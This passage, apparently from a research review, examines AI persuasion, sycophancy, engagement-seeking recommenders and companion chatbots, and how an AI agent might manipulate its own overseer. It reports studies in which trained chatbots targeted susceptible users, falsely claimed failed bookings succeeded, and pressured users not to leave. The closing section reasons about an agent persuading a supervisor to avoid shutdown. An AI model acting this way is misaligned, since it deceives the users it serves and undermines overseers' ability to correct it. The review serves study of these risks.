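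This suggests that the advantage came from volume more than from a better understanding of each listener. Human persuaders who relied on stories, open questions or their partner's values did no better than those who relied on facts. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why more claims persuade better, but one explanation they offer is that with more arguments, one is more likely to suit the listener. If so, a system that can send thirty arguments needs less planning, because it doesn't have to predict which one will work.

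The AI advantage extended to raising money. Canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children competed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. The researchers had given the AI a strategy, which was to explain what individual donations achieve.

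### Manipulative tactics and success

Persuading many people with facts, even unreliable ones, is different from frightening them or making them feel guilty. Akbulut and colleagues separated the two in experiments that compared conversations with an AI model to information cards. The model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, always had a hidden goal. In one version, the researchers told it to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or make things up. The table gives the share of people who switched from the opposite side to the one that the cards or the model favoured.

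| Subject | Model told to use manipulative tactics | Model given only the goal | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

On public policy, an automated judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of the model's replies when the instructions asked for them and in 8.8% when they did not, but the difference between 49% and 46% was too small to be statistically significant. Petition signatures showed the same pattern, with both versions of the model doing better than the cards but neither clearly beating the other. The instruction to manipulate clearly made people more likely to change sides only on health, where the model without it did no better than the cards. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users.

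Some tactics may backfire. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while disparaging another group and casting doubt on other sources of information were associated with more. These are only correlations, and a model might appeal to guilt because a listener is already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues also found large differences between countries, especially between India and the other two countries, so the average result in one country may not predict how people in another will respond.

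### Who does the planning

In all these experiments, people did most of the planning. Researchers chose the position, recruited the audience and often told the model which strategy to follow. In an election, a campaigner would do this work. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for text conversations with the public. Preventing the model from planning would do little to stop these efforts, because the people running them do the planning.

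Model developers can also shape opinion. If rival campaigns all use the same few models, the developers gain influence by deciding which positions those models will argue for.

Public opinion may also shift without any planning. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, and those conversations can change their views even if nobody asked the chatbot to persuade them. A slant that a model learned from its training text would reach all of its users at once.

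An AI agent could in principle run a campaign itself, choosing audiences and timing its messages to win a vote. That would require the highest of the four levels of planning, which spans many people and conversations. But the individual messages could be as simple as those in a human campaign.

### Damage without a system that wants anything

According to an argument made in 2020, persuasion tools could do great damage even if no AI system had goals of its own. These tools would include software for testing propaganda, feeds that select what people read, chatbots, and assistants that coach a human persuader. None of them requires an AI that can do everything a person can. They would improve as their owners recorded more conversations and found cheaper ways to measure opinion.

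Political and religious movements would use AI persuasion tools to win converts and keep their own members loyal. The movements with the most money and data would have the best tools, so the public might end up in fewer, more rigid camps. People in those camps would find it harder to notice mistakes or agree on solutions, which could make wars more likely and problems such as AI safety harder to solve. Messages wouldn't have to be irresistible to cause harm, because even a modest loss of shared judgement would matter, including if progress were gradual and defences improved.

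Later experiments support part of this. In the 2025 study, the reward model learned from records of conversations and made a small model that anyone can download much more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and the number of false claims a persuader made had almost no relation to whether listeners thought their partner had lied. These results weaken the case that better tools will help the truth win, though they might, since information-rich conversations can teach people things.

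There is the least evidence on whether people would use such tools to reinforce their own beliefs. In the American election experiment, talking to a chatbot that shared someone's preference strengthened that preference only slightly. But the effect came from a single short chat, so it is weak evidence of what would happen over years of conversation with a system that someone chose because it agrees with them.

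### Reasons to expect smaller effects

The effect on a whole public depends on reach and durability as well as on persuasiveness. Roughly,

change in average opinion = share of people reached × average shift × share of the shift that lasts.

If 2% of a public has a conversation that moves people by 10 points, and 40% of the shift remains after a month, average opinion will then have moved by 0.02 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.08 points. A message that moves people by only one point but reaches 40% of the public would move average opinion by 0.16 points if the effect lasted equally well. Ben Tappin, an author of both Hackenburg studies, has argued that exposure matters more than persuasiveness in digital campaigns because exposure varies much more.

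Getting people's attention is probably the main constraint. The experiments paid their participants, and few voters would volunteer to argue about policy with an AI for nine minutes.

The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating four and a half months after the conversation. A campaigner could renew the effect by talking to people again, but nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

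Vargiu and Nai point out that outside an experiment, people also hear from the other side and can ignore any source they like. If two campaigns use equally persuasive systems and reach the same voters, their effects may largely cancel. This is less reassuring if one side has far more money, and it does little to address the worry about rigid camps, where each movement speaks mostly to its own members.

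Distrust can also make people harder to persuade. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT spent three rounds trying to correct people's misconceptions about economics. It was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. Knowing that a machine wrote something seems to offer less protection. Labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive, and the voters in the election experiments changed their views even though they knew what the chatbot was trying to do.

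Short chats alone therefore look unlikely to cause a sudden swing in a whole country's opinion. Small shifts can still decide a close election, though, and the argument that damage could build slowly depends on repeated use over years, which these experiments did not test.

### How rules and companies define the risk

The law is poorly suited to this kind of influence. The ban on manipulation in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act requires significant harm, and a two-point shift in opinion may not significantly harm any single voter. The article also covers harm to groups, but someone would still have to prove that the harm was significant and that the technique was banned. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for developers of large models, also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, according to Akbulut and colleagues. They used a lower threshold for harm in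 their own tests, partly because researchers can't ethically seriously harm participants and partly because small harms to individuals can add up across a society.

Google DeepMind has added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for managing severe risks. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, says it is meant to track models that could be misused to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in direct conversation, in ways that could cause severe harm. Mass-produced written messages like those Bai and colleagues tested therefore seem to fall outside it. King also contrasts harmful manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses, with beneficial persuasion, which uses facts to help people choose in their own interest. A chatbot that sends voters dozens of claims, many of them false,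 to benefit a campaigner doesn't fit neatly into either category.

In April 2025, OpenAI moved in the opposite direction and removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which serves a similar purpose to Google DeepMind's. The framework had tracked persuasion as a severe risk in 2023. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. That approach makes sense where a human campaigner does the planning and uses OpenAI's own service, but it gives the company no control over a campaigner who downloads a small model and trains it to persuade.

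## Flattery and telling people what they want to hear

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, means agreeing with or praising a listener beyond what the facts support. A chatbot flatters if it accepts a wrong answer because the user proposed it, or tells someone who behaved badly that they did nothing wrong. A campaigner has to test messages on a sample of readers to learn what works, but a system that flatters can often skip this step because people who ask for advice tend to reveal which answer they hope for. Language models can learn to flatter from human writing, in which people often defer to one another, and from training that rewards answers people approve of.

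### Deference that comes from human text

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, looked for flattery at each stage of training in five families of fairly small models. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without an added line such as "I think the answer is B". Models that had only learned to predict text, and had never been rewarded for pleasing anyone, already shifted towards the suggested answer. A professor's claim moved them further than a claim from a stranger who was usually wrong. Part of the effect isn't social, since mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's claim.

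Giving way in conversation had a different origin. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", models trained only on text mostly kept their correct answers. After further training, the released versions dropped more than half of the correct answers they were least sure of, and between 6% and 52% of those they were most sure of. If the user named a wrong alternative, most of the further-trained models gave up firm answers almost as readily as weak ones, whereas a model weighing evidence would defend the answers it was surer of.

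Approval may not be the only cause of this second behaviour. In one family of models, it was strongest after developers trained the model to imitate example answers, and training on people's preferences then reduced it. In another, it grew at every stage of training. Developers often take example answers from existing models, so the answers may carry the effects of earlier rewards. Yao and colleagues could not tell which part of the training was responsible.

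### From paired answers to a changed model

In training on approval, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater usually picks the better of two replies to the same message. Developers fit the reward function so that the difference between two replies' scores predicts how often raters prefer one to the other, then train the model on those scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a bias among raters passes through these steps.

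Suppose that a user states a false belief and that the model can either agree or correct it. Raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time. In the standard method, the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds:

reward for agreeing − reward for correcting = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.405.

In the idealised version of the last step, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β × reward) and rescales the results to add up to one. The number β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. If the model agreed 30% of the time to begin with, its new odds of agreeing are

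(0.3 / 0.7) × 1.5^β.

With β = 1, the model agrees 39% of the time, and with β = 4 it agrees 68% of the time, which is more often than the raters preferred agreement. This kind of training can turn a slight preference into a strong one, but it can only amplify behavior the model already shows. A model that agreed with the false belief one time in a thousand would do so only about five times in a thousand at β = 4.

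Real raters do sometimes have such a bias. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that raters were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for its truthfulness. Raters can therefore sometimes prefer a false reply that agrees with the user to one that corrects the user. In the same study, a model with 52 billion weights became more likely during reinforcement learning to give flattering feedback and to change its answers to suit the user, though not clearly more likely to repeat users' mistakes.

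Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward functions on questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a reply. For each question, they compared the scores of 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, selecting the best-scoring of several replies made flattery more common, and the effect grew with the number of replies. On the other questions, it made flattery less common, so training on approval can also make a model more truthful.

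None of this requires a plan. The rater judges a reply right after reading it, and what happens to the user later has no effect on the score. The reward function is literally a next-reaction forecast, because it predicts how a person will respond to one message. The trained model no longer needs the reward function, because training has built the forecast into how the model replies. This model is the forecaster from the fundraising example that was scored on warmth and might never ask for money.

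Because the problem comes from a single score, it can be corrected there. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for replies that agree with a false belief, just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement. In the example, the penalty would be 0.405 and the model would go back to agreeing 30% of the time. The penalty would not reduce that 30%, because it came from human text. Developers would also need a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a reply endorses a belief only by omission.

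### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version praised users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

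The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It also said that memory of past conversations sometimes made the problem worse. Willison (2025) quoted the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This was the company's own early assessment, and several things had changed at once, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

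Shapira and colleagues conjecture that flattery will be more common when the person who wrote a message also rates the replies. That person is likely to share any mistake in the message and will prefer a reply that repeats it. Thumbs-up buttons create this situation by having users rate replies to their own messages. Training on users' own feedback may also teach a system to single out the more susceptible users.

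OpenAI's checks failed for a related reason. Its automated tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery and went ahead. A trial that measures whether users like a model can miss flattery, just as a reward for being liked can. OpenAI has since said that it will test for flattery before each release and treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping one.

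Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones OpenAI wanted. Rewarding the model for immediate approval would explain its flattery without any such goal.

### What flattering answers do to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all of these posters were, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, which included forging a supervisor's signature. The Decoder describes a person who had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top answer on Reddit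 was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o commended the person's intention to clean up.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people talked with either a flattering or a critical chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The flattered group rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the criticised group, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

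People also rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again. Telling them that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers instructed the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as unjustified, so some of the difference may come from its criticism and not from the flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral chatbot instead. In a test with 1,099 people, one flattering conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These measures differ from feeling in the right or wanting to apologise, but the result is a reason to treat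 the larger figures with caution.

Their longest experiment lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants, most of whom discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. Compared with people given a neutral chatbot, those given a flattering one became more inclined to take their problems to it rather than to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with others. They felt increasingly understood by the chatbot even though it had no memory of earlier conversations. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, usually because they felt it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Developers who trained a model on choices like these would be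 rewarding flattery.

Cheng and colleagues' figures come from tests run between March and August 2025, according to the preprint posted under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The newest model tested was GPT-5. Flattery does not seem to be going away by itself. A Russian news report by Gubailovsky, *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more*, describes a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but flattery was one of three that had grown worse.

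Scores for flattery can also mislead. Yao and colleagues found that further training made models much firmer in their answers. A user's suggestion in the question then changed those answers less often, even though the models gave it no less weight. Such a model looks less sycophantic but is also harder to correct when it is wrong.

### Error, politeness or manipulation?

Sometimes a model accepts a user's mistake because it lacks the relevant knowledge. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) separated failures of knowledge from flattery in three models. Llama's failures came mainly from gaps in its knowledge, Qwen's mainly from flattery, and those of a GPT model from both. Greater competence did not reliably mean less flattery. A lack of knowledge can't explain the results of Yao and colleagues, who counted only questions that the model had answered correctly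 before the user objected.

Politeness is a better defence, since a tactful friend doesn't list every fault, but a chatbot can be kind to someone without telling them that they were right. Tact is mostly a matter of tone, and Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately from content. Whether a reply was warm or machine-like made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, but whether it endorsed their actions affected both.

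Whether flattery is manipulation depends on which of Carroll and colleagues' four questions one considers essential. Approval training creates an incentive to influence the listener. The influence is also largely hidden, since participants in the 2025 preprint called the flattering chatbot objective or fair about as often as the critical one. There is some evidence of harm. Intent is missing, at least on their definition, because nothing in the system has to reason about how praise will affect the user. If manipulation requires intent, flattery is better described as a manipulative product of training, and responsibility falls most naturally on developers who keep the reward after learning what it does. The deference that models copy from human text is harder to call manipulative, because no reward favoured it.

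### Flattery as the first step of a plan

The same compliment could also be the first step in a longer plan, and its wording would not show the difference. We can learn more from what a system does when flattery would please the user now but hurt a later goal. Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak draft. Praise pleases the user with probability 0.8 and honest criticism with probability 0.6. But criticism builds trust, so a later request from the chatbot will succeed with probability 0.5 after criticism and 0.3 after praise. A system that considers only the user's next reaction gives praise. A planner that chooses only to make the request succeed gives criticism, and would switch to praise if that became more likely to work.

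A planner should therefore flatter selectively, according to what each listener can later do for it, while a system with a trained habit should flatter anyone who seems likely to enjoy it. Selective flattery is not conclusive evidence of planning, because a habit can also depend on context. Ward and colleagues' test, in which the outcome is guaranteed, could also be used here, with the same limits, since a planner should stop flattering once the later request is certain to succeed.

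Evidence from inside a model could help show whether its flattery is planned. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic checked whether its Claude Mythos 5.2 model recognised tests. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored that recognition as connected to a concrete choice in 43% of them. Researchers could use the same approach to look for signs that a model represents a later request while choosing to praise someone.

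## Holding attention and building dependence

People become dependent on a chatbot over repeated exchanges, although it can flatter them in a single reply. Engagement capture, which is influence that keeps people using a system longer or more often than is good for them, builds up over days or months. A system can produce it without planning that far ahead if its training rewarded whatever brings people back. The reward then already reflects the later effect, so the period it covers can matter more than how far ahead the system plans when it is running.

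### Three evenings with a recommender

Suppose a recommender offers a viewer one video each evening for three evenings, either a documentary or the next episode of a serial. The viewer clicks on a documentary with probability 0.5. The probability of a click is only 0.3 for the serial's first episode, but the viewer's interest grows with each episode, so it rises to 0.6 for the second and 0.9 for the third.

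A recommender trained to maximise the next click offers a documentary every evening and gets 1.5 clicks on average. One trained to maximise the sum of the clicks offers the serial and gets

0.3 + 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.8.

Counting two evenings would not be enough, because two episodes get 0.9 clicks and two documentaries get 1.0. Many training methods also discount later rewards, multiplying them by a number γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. The serial is then better only if

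0.3 + 0.6γ + 0.9γ² > 0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ²,

which requires γ to be above about 0.59. One setting in the training software can therefore decide whether the recommender gives up clicks tonight to build a habit.

Causal influence diagrams help researchers find such incentives before anyone builds the system. A diagram has nodes for the system's decisions, relevant facts about the world and rewards, with arrows from causes to effects. In this example, one path goes from Monday's video to Monday's click, and another goes from Monday's video through the viewer's habit on Tuesday to Tuesday's click. The path through the habit leads to reward if all three clicks count as reward, but not if only Monday's does.

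Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) call this an instrumental control incentive in *Agent Incentives*. A system has one over the viewer's habit if the system's choice changes the expected reward through its effect on the habit. To check, suppose the recommender offers the first episode on Monday but the viewer's habit develops as if the recommender had offered a documentary. Tuesday's episode would then get a click with probability 0.3 and Wednesday's with probability 0.6, and the expected total would fall from 1.8 clicks to 1.2. Monday's choice therefore adds 0.6 expected clicks through the habit.

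Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path runs from the decision, through the thing in question, to a reward. The path shows that the incentive is possible, but not how strong it is, and this conclusion is reliable only if the diagram's arrows are correct. A viewer can also form the habit when the recommender has no incentive to create it. If the serial's first episode happened to be the most clickable video on Monday, the next-click recommender would offer it too, and the habit would form as a side effect.

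They also considered the redesign mentioned earlier, which rewards predicted clicks instead of real ones. Even where this stops the system from earning reward by changing the user's opinions, its recommendations would become outdated, because people's interests also change for reasons unrelated to the recommendations. Someone who took up politics would keep getting recommendations based on their old interests.

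### Simulated users whose tastes can change

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) used simulated users in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* because experiments that try to change real users' opinions raise ethical problems. They say that a recommender exploits "user tampering" if it recommends something that the same training would not have taught it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. This resembles Kenton and colleagues' test for agents, applied only to the effect on those preferences.

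Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned reward for clicks. A "strong left" user began with a 0.4 probability of clicking on left-wing articles and 0.1 for the others. Following some research on social media, they assumed that articles from the opposing side make people more partisan, and so more likely to click on articles from their own side.

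The recommender learned by trial and error how much reward tends to follow each choice in each situation. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which made them more left-wing. It spent the second half of the session showing them left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users and gave centrists centrist articles. The same pattern appeared with kinds of users it had not been trained on.

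The finished recommender only looks up which choice has the highest learned value, even though its behavior looks like a plan in three stages. Training put the stages in order by crediting early recommendations with later clicks. The strategy wasn't necessary for a good result, since a simple rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful source earned similar rewards. Training still settled on tampering each time the researchers repeated it.

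In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared the two horizons directly. Their simulated users drifted towards preferences that the available content would satisfy, and users with some preferences were more predictable than users with others. The researchers measured engagement, then scored the same choices by the preferences users had at the start and by those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. In the versions with penalties, these two scores also counted towards the reward.

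| What the recommender maximised | Engagement | Score by original preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Whole sequence | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next choice, with penalties | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Whole sequence, with penalties | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender raised engagement by about a third, but left users choosing things they would originally have considered worthless. The next-choice recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less far. With penalties, though, the long-horizon recommender did best by both of the other standards. Leaving someone's tastes alone can take foresight too, so a short horizon isn't always safer. Both studies deliberately used simulations that reward changing the user. They show that training can find strategies for doing this, but not how often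 it does so on real platforms.

A short-horizon reward may also fail to keep a system's horizon short. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it did not exist. In one of their tests, a selfish move gained the learner half a point immediately but lost it a full point on the next turn. The reward counted only the current turn, so the learner should always have been selfish, and simple learners almost always were. The researchers then added an outer procedure that trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many learners now gave up the immediate half point, although the reward had not changed. One reason is that the outer procedure compares copies after several turns, by which time earlier restraint has raised their scores.

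In a simulated news service, the same procedure made the recommender better at predicting clicks. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and made the mix of users change faster. A company could do something similar by accident if it trained a chatbot on ratings of single replies but kept whichever version had the most active users after a month. Choosing versions this way rewards effects that take a month to appear.

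### Language models trained on users' ratings

Unlike recommenders, which choose among items that other people made, a chatbot writes its own messages and can adapt them to the reader. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training a chatbot on feedback from its users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. Each round of training made the chatbot more likely to produce replies like those in the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and less likely to produce replies like those in the worst-rated sixteenth. The next round used conversations with the updated chatbot.

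There were four settings, with conversations of one or two turns:

- In therapy-like conversations, users described a temptation such as gambling or drinking.
- In booking conversations, the chatbot's booking tool always failed, but users could not see the error.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful.
- In political conversations, users asked questions that revealed their opinions.

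When every user gave feedback that the chatbot could exploit, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The therapy chatbot encouraged people to give in to temptation. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded or suggested the trip was a bad idea.

People with a gambling problem probably wouldn't all reward a therapist for encouraging them to gamble, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, only some of whom would rate harmful encouragement highly. Even when these susceptible users made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The reward did not discourage this, because average ratings rise most when a system treats the two groups differently.

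In that experiment, the chatbot saw a short profile of each user, and the susceptible users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Further tests, in which half the users were susceptible, showed that it did not need such an obvious clue. When the profiles differed only in favourite colour, it learned to target people who liked red, and did so faster than before. When there were no profiles, it could still learn to tell the groups apart using only the conversation. In the hardest version, both groups opened with identical messages and differed only in how they continued. The chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of those conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

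This kind of targeting requires a model of the listener but almost no planning ahead. The chatbot only has to learn which signs go with which reaction, and training can make that a habit. Williams and colleagues also tried rewarding conversations of up to ten turns, but harmful behaviour did not increase much compared with one or two turns. They attributed this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence about what better long-horizon methods would produce.

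The safeguards they tried had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought it safer. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in many cases, though no version of this filter was clearly the best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking, which the filter often missed.

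Ordinary tests also missed much of the problem. Training on exploitable feedback often left scores for flattery and toxic language unchanged. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. A test that averages over typical users will rarely include the people whom the system treats badly.

The researchers also had the chatbot write private reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the chatbot almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often expressed willingness to deceive people for their own benefit. This could be evidence of intent, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer. Training may have taught the chatbot a habit of giving harmful advice, which it then rationalized.

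The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated, and real people may give less exploitable feedback. Still, the 2% result means that only a few people would need to give exploitable feedback. Larger models, with up to 27 billion weights, learned the same kinds of behaviour.

### Companion apps and the moment of goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and most of them earn more when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how these chatbots respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. On five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies to these goodbyes used emotional pressure, such as guilt, hints of something the user would miss, or role-played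 physical restraint. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. It was zero on the sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish.

In an experiment, 1,161 people talked with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six scripted replies. After a polite farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. When the chatbot said it had one more thing to say, people stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When it pleaded with them not to leave, they stayed for 42 seconds. Enjoyment did not explain these effects. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed to hear the one more thing. Anger helped explain the extra messages but not the extra time. In a sample of people who replied, three quarters repeated that they wanted to go.

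The chatbot produced these effects with one fixed sentence, so it didn't need to predict how a particular listener would respond. But the tactics may not benefit a company in the long run. In another experiment, the same replies made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app. Rewarding a chatbot for minutes per session would favour such replies, but rewarding it for keeping users for six months might not. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of the older chatbot Zo, found that the users with the longest conversations came back less often. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that conversation length and return rate, two common measures of engagement, can favour different behaviour.

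In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly, for instance by showing personality, simulated emotion and interest in the person. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults talked with one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for a month. In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

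Attachment did not fade in the same way. People who used relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month even as they felt less understood. Most of the increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose access, so the approaching end may partly explain it. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health.

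These results suggest that dependence can arise even when it isn't part of the reward. A developer who trained a model on ratings of first conversations would make it warmer than users would want after a month, and they would become more attached to it as a side effect. Both appeal and attachment peaked at moderate warmth. By the researchers' measure, chatbots became steadily more relationship-seeking between 2023 and 2025.

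Some dependence may develop without specially chosen messages. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults with AI partners, people said they stayed because the companion was always available, demanded little effort and spared them the guilt of burdening friends. Any competent chatbot offers much of that. Companions can also make people feel needed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that companions engage people's urge to look after others as well as their need for support. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) cites research in which people who depended on the companion Replika often saw it as having needs they had to meet. A chatbot that begs its user to stay would encourage that belief, although in the short conversations De Freitas and colleagues studied, guilt did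 not explain why people stayed.

### Is this just product design?

Television writers plan cliffhangers and shops plan loyalty cards to keep people coming back. Companion apps could work the same way, with people choosing the tactics and the model only supplying the words. The contrast between Flourish and the other apps gives this view some support, because it suggests that a company's aims affect how its chatbot behaves.

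But people can choose the aim without choosing the tactics. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company behind Chai trained for engagement. The company built a reward model from automatic records of user behavior, generated several possible replies to each message and rejected those that the reward model scored poorly. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%. The developers chose to pursue engagement and decided how to measure it, while the reward model learned from users which replies would achieve it, one reply at a time. Two years later, Chai had the lowest rate of emotional pressure when users said goodbye among the five apps that used any, so training for engagement need not lead to that tactic.

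The goodbye study can't show where the tactics came from. A company might have written them into a chatbot's instructions, training on engagement might have favoured them, or the chatbots might have copied them from fiction, in which lovers often beg each other to stay. The source is clearer in the simulations. Nobody told Kasirzadeh and Evans' recommender to show people articles they disliked, or Williams and colleagues' chatbot to look for gullible users. The researchers created conditions that rewarded these strategies, and the systems learned them in training.

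So the objection is right about who sets the goal, and probably about who is responsible, but it is often wrong about who works out how to achieve that goal. An outside investigator can find a scripted plea by reading a chatbot's instructions, but can find a habit learned from reward only by looking at how the chatbot treats different people. A company could truthfully say that none of its staff had decided to target lonely users, even if its chatbot was targeting them.

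## Manipulating one particular overseer

Overseer manipulation means influencing a person who has authority over a system so that the system can avoid correction or shutdown, or gain resources such as money, computing power or wider access. A chatbot can raise its average rating by exploiting a few susceptible users, even if it gains nothing from anyone else, but an agent that needs one supervisor's permission has to succeed with that particular person.

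### Why a failed attempt costs more

Suppose that a message persuades one listener in ten. A campaigner who sends it to a million voters wins over 100,000 of them, but an agent that sends it to its supervisor will probably fail. If failure cost nothing, the agent could keep trying, and 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

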